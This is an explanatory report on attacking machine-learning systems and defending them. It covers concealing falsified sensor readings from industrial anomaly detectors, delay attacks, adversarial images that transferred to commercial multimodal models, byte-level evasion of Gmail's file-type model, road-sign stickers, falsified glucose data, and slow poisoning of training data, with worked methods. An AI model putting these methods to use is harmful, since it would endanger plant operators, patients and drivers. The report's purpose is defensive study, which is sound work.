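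The attacker has to finish each calculation before the next reading is due, a deadline that attacks on image classifiers usually don't have. The white-box method took 0.6 seconds on average for the testbed, which reported every second, while the trained black-box network took about 5 milliseconds.

Untampered sensors add unpredictable noise. Zizzo and colleagues aimed for 90% or 95% of the alarm threshold to leave room for it, but noise still caused all three of their failed attacks. Some values, such as whether a pump is on or off, can't be adjusted slightly.

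The most important constraint on the attacker is how the plant is wired. In both studies, the attackers changed the readings on their way to the detector, which didn't interfere with the physical attack. Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the detector and the PLC received the same data, so the attacker's false readings had to both deceive the detector and make the controller do the damage. Even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future behaviour, the researchers found no effective attack. They tested only one detector, but the result suggests that where a detector gets its data may matter more than which model it uses.

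### Genuine readings that arrive late

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attacker on the network between a PLC and its sensors and valves who delays some messages by a fraction of a second without altering any values. A late reading is still false when the controller uses it. If a valve passes 2 litres a second and the command to close it arrives 0.15 seconds late, an extra 0.3 litres goes into the tank.

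The attack was meant to slowly wear out equipment and spoil the product. One program chose when to interfere and for how long, and another chose which messages to delay. Both learned by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. The reward was higher when the process was disturbed more and when a detector was less likely to flag the attack. Pasikhani and colleagues also tried using one program for both tasks, but it learned more slowly and the detectors caught it more often.

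The researchers trained the programs in a simulation, then tested them on a physical rig that uses commercial industrial equipment to mix liquids from two tanks in a third. Five detectors, each using a different type of neural network, monitored the network traffic. The patient version of the attack, called "low and slow" in the paper, left the process about 3% off its set points over 100 runs. A more aggressive version left it 9% off.

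The table shows how the five detectors performed against random delays and against the patient attack. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays, the "extreme attack" | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Patient attack, no knowledge of the detector | 0.69 to 0.70 | about 0.51 |
| Patient attack, partial knowledge | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
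| Patient attack, full knowledge | 0.001 or less | 0.52 to 0.75 |

The paper stresses recall, but the second row is worse than its recall suggests because about half of the alarms were false. Operators who get one false alarm for every real one may stop responding to any of them. Few outsiders would have the full knowledge that the last row assumes.

For the aggressive attack with partial knowledge, the paper reports a recall of 0.294 for one detector, but the precision and F1 score beside it imply about 0.594. The paper's largest reduction in recall for that level of knowledge, 69%, is based on the lower number. Another detector's recall fell by 68%, so the overall result hardly changes.

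Delaying 10% of events by random amounts of up to 120 milliseconds, which requires no training, cut average recall to 0.47. The trained attacker cut it to 0.18 and increased the number of times the equipment switched by 7.9%, against 3.2% for the random delays. The random delays alone had a substantial effect, which fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers rarely need refined methods.

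According to Pasikhani and colleagues, the attack best suits mixing, dosing and filtration, where storage and ordinary variation can hide small delays, whereas a delay of milliseconds may be obvious in fast machinery or safety systems. At the water works, a half-second delay would hardly change the chlorine level in the town, because water stays in the treated-water tank for much longer than that. Extra wear on the dosing pump is the more plausible harm.

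*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes a related attack on industrial intrusion detection that also changes when observations arrive but not their values. Defences that only look for impossible values would miss both attacks.

### Simulation and hardware

None of these experiments took place in a working plant, and they differ in how much of the physical side was real.

| Experiment | Source of the readings | How the researchers applied the attack |
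|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated test grids | In the simulation |
| Erba and colleagues, BATADAL | Simulated water network | In software, on the simulated data |
| Erba and colleagues, WADI | Recordings from a physical testbed | In software, on the recordings |
| Erba and colleagues, live test | The physical testbed while it was running | Real changes to pumps and valves, with the false readings simulated |
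| Zizzo and colleagues | Recordings from a physical testbed | In software, on the recordings |
| Pasikhani and colleagues, main test | A physical mixing rig | Real delays on the rig, after training in simulation |
| Pasikhani and colleagues, three factory scenes | Simulated factory equipment | In the simulation |

The live test by Erba and colleagues came closest to trying falsified values on hardware. They disturbed the testbed in five ways, of which the detector caught four, and both concealment methods then hid all of them. The attacker controlled all 62 sensors, so the test shows that the false values can be calculated fast enough, but not whether controlling four sensors would be enough on a running plant. During seven hours of normal operation, the detector also gave two false alarms of ten minutes each, or about seven a day. Lowering the threshold to catch a careful attacker would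 add more.

### Checks against physical laws

A check against a physical law doesn't depend on training data, so it applies to situations that the plant has never recorded. But it is also clear what the check tests, so an attacker who knows the law can choose false readings that obey it. False data injection on a power grid works this way, because the grid's residual test checks readings against the equations of power flow.

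The benefit is that the attacker has to falsify more sensors. Hiding the falling level in the draining tank, for example, also requires a false flow reading. If the plant adds a second outflow meter on another PLC, the attacker has to falsify that as well.

The result by Liu and colleagues means that a grid operator must secure at least *n* meters, because an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* can always make an undetectable change. In the example with two power lines, *n* is 1, and securing any one of the three meters stops the attack. A grid with 300 state variables needs at least 300 secure meters, and they must be in the right places.

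There is less evidence about learned detectors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which deals with false data about crowds, reviews recent attacks that search only among physically consistent readings, because detectors reject the others. It found no study that measured how much a strict conservation law reduces the attacker's options. Pasikhani and colleagues excluded detectors that use such laws from their tests, so their results don't show whether the delaying attack would get past one. The researchers suggest setting fixed limits in the PLC on how quickly a value may change and how far the process may lag behind a command, which would be cheap and easy for engineers to understand.

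### Secret changes to the process

An operator can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date by changing *H*, from the earlier algebra, without announcing it. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force of the engineering association IEEE, lists this "moving target defense" among the protections for power grids.

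Suppose the operator adjusts the second of the two power lines so that it carries 1.5 times as much as the first. The total is still 20 megawatts, so the lines now carry 8 and 12, and *H* becomes (1, 1.5, 2.5). An attacker who still uses the old pattern adds (2, 2, 4), which gives 10, 14 and 24. The best estimate is now 9.58, and the size of the residual is about 0.56 instead of 0. This reveals the attack only if the meters are precise enough for a threshold below 0.56. A larger adjustment would leave a larger residual but move the lines further from how the operator wants to run them.

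An attacker who can read the meters before changing them can work out the new pattern immediately from the true readings of 8, 12 and 20, and then add (2, 3, 5) so that the residual is 0 again. In a real grid with hundreds of unknowns and noisy meters, working out the new pattern would take many readings, and the defence helps only while the operator changes the grid faster than the attacker can learn each new pattern.

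A water works could do something similar by slowing a pump for a few minutes at a random time and checking that the flow and pressure respond. This would expose an attacker who was replaying old readings. An attacker generating false readings in real time would have to calculate a believable response quickly enough to pass the check. Erba and colleagues assumed that the SCADA system never sends such test commands, so their results don't show whether their attacks would get past one.

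### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Erba and colleagues argue that it doesn't apply to their type of detector, which learns only from normal operation. Pasikhani and colleagues could use it because their detectors also learned from examples of attack traffic.

After 100 rounds of adversarial training, recall against the patient attacker with partial knowledge rose from 0.28–0.37 to 0.43–0.50. Against an attacker with full knowledge it rose only to 0.05–0.07, so the detectors still missed more than nine-tenths of the attack. In a separate test of combined defences, training against a fixed attacker gave a recall of 0.49, and training against an attacker who kept adapting gave 0.45. The best combination, which added a detector trained by reinforcement learning, reached 0.52. Adversarial training helps against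 an attacker who has to guess, but a plant that relies on it alone would still miss about half of that attack.

### Readings that the attacker can't change

The defences that depend least on the attacker's ignorance are those that limit which readings the attacker can change. Sensors can sign their messages cryptographically, so that nobody on the network can alter them unnoticed. Erba and colleagues accept that full authentication would eventually stop their attack between the PLCs and SCADA, but it has a cost, and many plants run decades-old devices that don't support it. An attacker could also still target the computers that run the detector and the historian. Signatures don't help if someone puts the probe in a bucket of properly treated water, because the sensor would sign the misleading reading.

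Giving the detector the same data as the controller also helps, as the earlier study suggested, but the water works example shows why this isn't enough alone. Suppose an attacker adds a small, slowly growing error to the chlorine reading. The PLC receives a value that is slightly too high and lowers the dose until the reading is back at 0.80 milligrams per litre. Over several days, the true level falls a long way while the reported one barely moves, so a detector that checks only chlorine finds nothing wrong. The dosing pump's speed reveals the attack, because it is far too low for the amount of water going through the plant.

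To keep the readings consistent, the attacker would also have to falsify the pump speed and the water flow, and perhaps the weight of the chlorine tank, which is emptying more slowly than it should. This is harder if each reading travels by a different route. When the readings disagree, the operators need fallback controls to run the plant without the model. If the readings never disagree, the deception lasts until a technician next tests the water by hand, which could be a day later.

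## How can a model be fooled by someone with no access to the network?

Digital signatures and separate cables protect a reading on its way to a model, but some models have to accept input from unvetted sources. A car's camera photographs whatever is beside the road, a mail server accepts files from strangers, and an insulin app relies on whichever glucose meter the patient bought. An attacker can get input to such a model by putting up a poster or sending an email.

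The attacker's difficulty is that the altered input must still serve its other purpose. Drivers should notice nothing odd about the sign, and a malicious file must still run on the victim's computer.

### Finding an adversarial example

An attacker can run training almost in reverse, by leaving the model's parameters alone and adjusting the input to make the error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

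*x* is the original input, *y* is the right answer and *f* is the model. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right one, and *δ* is the attacker's change to the input. ‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and *ε* is the limit on it. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, mostly set *ε* at 8/255. A pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255, so each pixel can get at most 8 steps lighter or darker, about 3% of the range.

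The attacker solves this in small steps, using a method called projected gradient descent. Each step uses the gradient to make every pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. Zhang and colleagues took 15,000 such steps for each image.

A simple model shows why such small changes add up. It multiplies each of 2,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above 0. Brightness here runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.03. If the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and lightens every pixel with a negative one, the total falls by 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.013. A model can therefore handle dirt, fog and camera noise well and still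 fail on a pattern calculated to fool it.

### Why a copy is often enough

Calculating the pattern requires the model's parameters, which most companies keep secret. An attacker without them can calculate it on a similar model and rely on transferability, as with the detector trained on stolen historian data.

The simple model shows why this can work. Suppose the copy's weights have the same sign as the original's for three pixels in four. The pattern then pushes 1,500 of the original's pixels in the harmful direction and 500 the other way, so the total still falls by 0.3. Real networks are far more complicated, but *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reviews research that similarly links transfer to patterns that line up with the weights of both models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between closely related designs, such as a small and a large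 version of the same network, because they learn to respond to similar features. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can calculate one pattern that fools several different copies, which makes it more likely to fool the target as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer to commercial models that interpret images, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, without access to the models' parameters. They used several freely available image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, and adjusted each image until its numbers resembled those of a different picture. In one test they altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug linked to severe birth defects, to match a picture of a supplement for pregnant women. They had to raise *ε* to 32/255, probably because the models are good at reading the text on a box. Five of six models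 then described the drug as safe in pregnancy in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it.

Making a model give any wrong answer is easier than making it give a particular one. Zhang and colleagues altered 90 photographs of public figures, each to resemble another person on their list. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the photograph was altered to resemble in only 22% to 54%.

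Attacks also often fail to transfer from the copy to the target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depends on the relationship between the two models. A company can't treat a failed attack as evidence that its model is robust, because the attacker may only have picked an unsuitable copy.

An attack on a camera or scanner must also work in the physical world. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), Acharya, Barnett and colleagues printed and scanned 20,000 altered images of the small ovals that US voters fill in on ballots, trying to make a model count blank ovals as votes. (US elections have not yet fully adopted such models.) The attackers knew nothing about the model's design or parameters. Results on paper differed greatly from results on the digital images, and the gap was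 larger than for attacks with full knowledge of the model. Success rates measured only on digital files are therefore a poor guide to how well a printed sticker will work.

### The model that chooses the scanner

Gmail checks attachments in stages because its most thorough scanners take too much time and computing power to run on every file. A quick first check looks for known malware. Software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. Magika, a small neural network that Google has published for anyone to use, does part of this sorting. It recognises 113 file types from 1,536 bytes taken from the beginning, middle and end of each file.

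Magika only identifies a file's type, but if it labels a malicious PDF as something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it. Gmail adopted Magika because it was more accurate than the older rules on many important file types, and Google reported that it sent 11% more files to specialised document scanners. The change improved security against ordinary malware, but it also made the later checks depend on a model whose developers had said openly that it wasn't designed to withstand attacks.

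Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind measured that dependence in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. The published model had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so any outsider had white-box knowledge of Gmail's model. Bytes can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so the researchers limited how many they altered. They used the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tried replacements and kept whichever raised the loss most. To keep each file working, they changed only parts that don't affect what it does, such as comments.

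| What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Files that Magika misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with no need to keep the file working | 5 | 90% |
| The model itself, with the file still working | 13 | 90% |
| One copy, trained separately | 10 | 35% |
| Many copies, against the new defence | 50 | 20% |

The second row covers seven common formats, including PDF and Word files, and 13 bytes is less than 1% of what Magika reads. All these percentages measure Magika's mistakes, not malware that reached an inbox. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the whole pipeline once, by sending an altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, so that the quick first check wouldn't stop it.

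Simple rules elsewhere in Gmail made the attack harder than the table suggests. Gmail refuses any attachment whose name ends in .exe, and it appeared to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it. The researchers therefore had to remove the ending from the file's name. Some computers will still open a file without an ending correctly, but others won't, and some recipients will be less likely to try.

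Keeping a retrained model secret cut the success rate of an attacker who trained one copy to 35%, but an attacker who trained many copies succeeded almost as often as before. Adversarial training protected the model only up to the number of altered bytes used in training. Training against 15 altered bytes also cut its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, which would be a large loss for a service that handles billions of messages.

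The defence Gmail adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, and adds less than a microsecond per file. One round mixes the bytes enough that an attacker without the key can't predict how a change to the file will alter the model's input, but leaves enough structure for the model to learn the file types. The researchers allowed the attacker 512 copies of the model, each trained with a different key.

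The defence doesn't stop someone who steals the key or can send the real model a very large number of test files. Changing many bytes at random still causes errors. The researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the pipeline, which is more realistic than aiming for a model that never makes mistakes.

Other organisations may have models in a similar position that they haven't listed as security risks. For example, a hospital program that sorts scans by urgency decides how soon a doctor looks at each one. The office mail filter at the imaginary water works is another example, because the false supplier manual has to get past it first.

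### Stickers on road signs

Researchers have been using printed posters and stickers to make models misread traffic signs since at least 2017. Some attacks hide a real sign from the model, and others make it detect a sign that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, but most later work tested isolated models.

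In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They took the three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, computed each one on two public models, and put the results on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car read both kinds of sign, so this gave 30 combinations, and they ran each three times.

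In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign correctly every time. In the other two, both involving one car's reading of stop signs, the attack succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but a low average can conceal a product that fails completely. The original papers had reported transfer rates of just 18.9% and 46.1% for the two attacks that succeeded.

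Unlike a model on its own, a car can respond to a sign that is no longer there. Wang and colleagues showed four cars a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded. Their software stores a detected sign until the car has passed its location, whereas ordinary tracking software keeps an object for about three seconds at most.

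If a car remembers each sign it detects, hiding a real sign becomes harder and planting a false one becomes easier. Suppose the car has *m* chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack independently fools the model on each one with probability *p*. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, which has probability *pᵐ*. To plant a false sign, it has to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. If *p* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and planting about 97%. A test of the model alone would show a 50% success rate for both attacks.

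Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to recalculate earlier results. The three hiding attacks had fooled the model on 47.5% to 87.1% of images when the attacker had full knowledge of it, but Wang and colleagues estimated a success rate of 5.2% to 45.1% against a car with such a memory. For one project that had published both kinds of attack, they estimated that hiding would succeed 12.4% of the time and planting 64.2% when transferred to other models. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each detection is independent of the last. But a sticker that works at 20 metres probably works at 19 as well, so the true gap between hiding and planting may be narrower.

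The memory can't explain all the road test results, because the one car without it resisted all six of its attack combinations, and the only car that an attack fooled had it. The cars' models may have had too little in common with the public ones. Speed also matters. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park they used. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had many more chances to detect each sign than they would on a road. The tests may therefore understate how often hiding a sign would work in traffic.

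Planting a false sign has since worked much better on commercial systems. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a model detects as traffic signs. An attacker could print one on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. The pictures fooled sign readers from two leading car brands in 97% of tests. In a separate driving test, they triggered an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

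A manufacturer could require several matching detections before the car stores a sign. This would make it harder to plant a fake sign but easier to hide a real one, so the right number of detections depends on whether missing a stop sign or stopping suddenly on a motorway is worse.

### False readings from a glucose meter

Medical devices raise a different problem, because the model's manufacturer often doesn't know what equipment will supply its data. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, examined d-Nav, an app authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that recommends insulin doses. A patient can type in glucose readings, or the app can receive them from a connected meter. If someone alters the readings to make glucose appear too high, the app may recommend too much insulin, which can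 lower the patient's blood sugar to a fatal level. This can happen even if the app has no flaw. The false data could come through the meter, the phone or the home router, all made by other companies.

The attacker in this case needs access to some equipment, remotely or from within radio range. But that equipment is in the patient's home, where nobody monitors it, and the attacker never has to enter the systems of the hospital or the app's manufacturer.

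Mitra and colleagues listed the parts that could connect to the app, searched public databases for known flaws in each, and had a language model describe how an attacker might use them. They did not test these attacks on the app, and their method ignores any safety margins a device has. It identifies where false data could enter, but not how likely an attack is or whether it would harm anyone. In an earlier review of 15 medical devices that contain models, the same group judged 11 vulnerable to false data.

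*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most concrete evidence. It describes an attack on a published model that predicts glucose levels, used as a stand-in for a deployed system, with recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The attack changed only the glucose sensor readings. When the patient was fasting and the true level was normal, the altered readings made the model predict high glucose in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the patient. After meals, the range was 44% to 98%.

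These figures are weaker evidence about machine learning than they seem. The altered readings had to fall within the high range, at 125 mg/dL or more for a fasting patient, so the attack mostly consisted of reporting high glucose to a model that predicts glucose. An ordinary dose calculator would also have given a wrong result. The model's other data partly protected it, and Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that the models of patients with richer records were harder to fool.

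Manufacturers have trouble assessing this risk in advance because patients and clinics connect the equipment after they buy the device. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated the search for known flaws and applied it to five FDA-cleared devices, including d-Nav. After checking the results by hand, they counted 36 flaws in the connected technology that could let someone insert false data, 14 of them unpatched. The count may be low because they searched only public documents, which leave out much of the technology. But some of the flaws are in equipment that a device can use and not every patient has.

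Some manufacturers assess only their own software. Elnawawy and colleagues describe an eye-disease detector whose developers had considered a range of security risks to the program, but not to the retinal camera that supplies its images. The camera came with a computer running Windows 7, which had known flaws. Mitra and colleagues found that for more than 65% of the FDA-authorised devices that use machine learning, the public summary described no security assessment or an inadequate one. A summary can omit work the company did, so this is weak evidence about any single product. Recent summaries mention security more often.

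The glucose experiment also suggests a simple protection. The attacker could read the patient's finger-prick results but couldn't change them, because the patient types them in by hand. An app could ask for a finger-prick test before recommending an unusually large dose and refuse to continue if the result disagreed with the sensor. The same check would catch a faulty sensor, which is the more common danger. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 reports of adverse events involving medical devices with machine learning between 2015 and 2024. About 61% of the reported problems concerned poor or inaccurate inputs or missed diagnoses.

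## How can training data be corrupted, and how little is enough?

The altered road sign and the false glucose reading fool a model after it has been trained. To poison a model, an attacker needs access to its training data, and in a plant many people handle that data.

### From the sensor to the retrained model

At the water works, each month's readings go through seven steps before the anomaly detector learns from them.

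| Step | What happens | Who could alter the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A probe measures the chlorine | A technician, or anyone who can reach the probe or its cable |
| PLC and SCADA | They collect the readings and pass them on | An intruder in the control network, or a supplier with a remote connection |
| Historian | It stores the readings | Anyone with write access, including whoever uses the detector's account |
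| Export | An engineer copies the month's records to another computer | Anyone with an account on that computer |
| Cleaning | A script drops invalid rows and joins files from different systems | Anyone who can edit the script |
| Labelling | Staff mark the periods when something was wrong, so that the detector trains only on normal operation | The operators who keep the log and the engineer who applies it |
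| Retraining | A program fits the model and sets the alarm threshold | Whoever runs the training computer, or the supplier of the program |

The same corruption can happen by accident. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* lists missing labels, logs whose times don't match the readings, and careless merging of exported files as causes. If an operator logs a dosing fault as starting at 14:00 when it began at 13:40, twenty minutes of faulty readings enter the training data as normal. The detector has no examples of attacks for comparison, so it learns to treat such readings as normal.

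The point where an attacker intervenes affects how easy the corruption is to find later. An engineer can find an edit to the historian by comparing the historian's data with a backup or with the PLC's own log. A false reading from the probe is harder to find because it is the original record, so every later copy matches it.

### What the attacker wants the model to learn

Some poisoning only makes the model worse. The attacker fills the training data with errors until the detector misses faults or raises constant false alarms. This kind is the easiest to notice because the retrained model does badly on ordinary tests.

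Poisoning to conceal an attack is more selective. The attacker plans a particular attack, such as reporting an empty tank as full, and poisons the training data so that the detector misses that attack but otherwise works normally. An engineer who tests the new detector on data from ordinary days will find nothing wrong with it.

A backdoor has an even narrower effect, and testers can't detect it unless their tests happen to include the trigger. An attacker can also plant one by tampering with the finished model file, without access to the training data.

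### A slow shift, in numbers

Concealment doesn't require write access to anything if the detector keeps learning from live readings. Consider a very simple detector that keeps a running average *m* and raises an alarm when a reading *x* differs from it by more than 5. If there is no alarm, it updates the average:

m = 0.9m + 0.1x

The average starts at 50, and the attacker wants the detector to accept a reading of 70. Sending 70 immediately would raise an alarm, so the attacker always sends the highest reading that passes, *m* + 5. The new average is 0.9*m* + 0.1(*m* + 5) = *m* + 0.5, so it rises by 0.5 at every step.

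| Step | Average before | Reading sent | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 51 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 55 |
| 30 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 65 |

After 30 steps the average is 65, and a reading of 70 passes. No reading along the way sets off an alarm, so retraining only on data that raised no alarm does not stop this attack, though many plant operators might assume it does.

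*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proved the general result for detectors of this type, including those that average many measurements at once. If the alarm distance is *r* and each new reading has a weight of 1/*n*, the best possible attack moves the average by *r* × *i*/*n* after *i* steps. In this example, that is 5 × 30/10 = 15. The proof assumes the attacker knows the current average exactly, which is easy here and harder in a large model.

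The formula also shows that giving each new reading less weight slows the attacker down. With a weight of 1/1,000, the same shift takes 3,000 steps, or just over two days at one reading a minute. A detector that weights all past readings equally is much harder to move, because each new reading is a smaller share of the total. If it starts from ten normal readings, a shift of 15 takes about 200 steps and a shift of 30 takes more than 4,000, compared with 30 and 60 steps for the running average. But this detector can't keep up with the seasons or a wearing pump, which was the reason for retraining it.

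Honest readings slow the attacker more reliably. Suppose a fraction *ν* of the readings comes from the attacker and the rest stay at 50. The average stops rising when the attacker's upward push equals the downward pull of the honest readings:

5ν = (1 − ν)(m − 50)

The largest lasting shift is therefore 5*ν*/(1 − *ν*), however long the attacker continues. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the readings can move the average by at most 0.56, one who supplies half can move it by 5, and one who supplies three-quarters can move it by 15. Kloft and Laskov derived this limit by assuming that the detector keeps learning from honest readings even when they look abnormal to it. If it discards them, the limit can fail, because once the average passes 55, the detector rejects honest readings of 50 as anomalies and learns only from the attacker. They therefore also considered a rule that stops the learning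 when false alarms become frequent.

If the attacker completely controls the only probe, *ν* is 1 and there is no limit. Adding a second chlorine probe on a separate PLC would lower *ν* to a half.

### Slow poisoning in experiments

Researchers first tried corrupting training data in detectors that monitor computer networks. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which normal traffic varies most, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The attacker controlled one site and planned to flood a route through the network. Before the flood, the attacker sent varying amounts of junk traffic along that route, so the detector came to treat large swings there as normal.

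The detector missed 4% of the floods when trained on clean data and 24% when the poisoning had added an average of 10% to the traffic on the route for one week. In a slower version, called "Boiling Frog", the attacker raised the volume by 5% a week and had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks. Giving PCA more directions didn't help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) followed with a fuller study and a defence.

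The first results for industrial detectors conflicted. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT recordings from the research water plant. Later that year, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai successfully poisoned an autoencoder on the same data.

Their attacker controlled one sensor, knew everything about the detector and knew when the plant would retrain it. The plant retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. They chose seven SWaT attacks in which a false tank level makes the PLC overfill or drain the tank. The simpler of their two methods applies the slow shift to whole stretches of readings. The attacker sends readings between normal behaviour and the planned deception, as close to the deception as the detector will accept, and moves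 closer after each retraining.

The detector examined between 2 and 30 consecutive readings at a time, depending on the test. At every sequence length, this method made it accept six of the seven attacks, after between 1 and 39 poisoned stretches. It accepted the seventh only when it examined two readings at a time. Longer sequences generally required more poisoned stretches. For one attack that reported a tank as too full, the number rose from 1 to 15. Halving the alarm threshold also increased the poison required and made some attacks impossible. On the SWaT data, the threshold could go even lower without causing false alarms.

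These were recordings, however, so the plant couldn't react to the attack. In a working plant, the PLC responds to each false reading, which changes the other readings and may expose the poisoning. To study this, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, moved the attack to a simulated chemical plant. Its controllers compensated for small and medium falsifications, while large ones immediately triggered the safety shutdown. Starting the same attack at a slightly different time could also change the outcome. The researchers needed an extensive search to find four attacks that did damage without being obvious, and they could rerun the simulation as often as they liked, whereas an attacker on a real plant gets far fewer attempts.

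They also tested what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong model. Poison designed for an autoencoder did not hide the attack from a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in a sequence, in any of 70 combinations of settings. But it reduced both models' errors by about the same amount, so a larger dose might have worked.

### The SWaT benchmark

Many plants build a detector from archived records and refresh it occasionally, while few retrain after every reading. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested the occasional-refresh case in August 2026. The researchers trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data, corrupted the training data in three ways, and measured how well each detector then caught attacks in clean test data.

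- *Random injection* adds randomly chosen recordings of attacks to the training data as if they were normal.
- *Similarity-targeted injection* adds the attack recordings that lie closest to the average normal state.
- *Feature noise* adds small random errors to normal records.

The corrupted records amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. The researchers repeated each test with three random seeds. They scored the detectors mainly by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.

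The table gives each detector's F1 on clean data and its lowest F1 across the 12 combinations of method and amount. The lowest F1 is the clean score minus the largest reported loss. A snapshot is the values of all 44 sensors and devices at one moment. The last column gives the false negative rate, the share of attacks the detector misses, when the training data is clean.

| Detector | How it judges a snapshot | Clean F1 | Worst F1 | Missed when clean |
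|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reproducing 30 snapshots in a row | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How isolated it is compared with its nearest neighbours in the training data | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | Spread of the angles to nearby training snapshots | 0.87 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Autoencoder | Error in reproducing one snapshot | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
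| K-nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training snapshot | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| PCA | Error after reducing it to the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Histogram-based score (HBOS) | How rare each value is, taken separately | 0.77 | 0.76 | 34% |
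| Cluster-based outlier factor (CBLOF) | Distance from the main clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Distance from a centre calculated without the most extreme data | 0.73 | 0.60 | 32% |

Random injection did the most damage, and 1% was enough to cut the F1 of the LSTM autoencoder, which had the best clean score, from 0.88 to 0.44. LOF fell from 0.88 to 0.40, and KNN and ABOD fell to about 0.3. PCA lost at most 0.045 at any amount, and the isolation forest lost nothing. The plain autoencoder declined gradually and scored lowest with 10% random injection.

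In this benchmark, 1% is roughly 2,800 snapshots, or about 45 minutes of readings taken every second. A plant that retrains monthly on readings taken at that rate would reach 1% with about seven hours of mislabelled operation.

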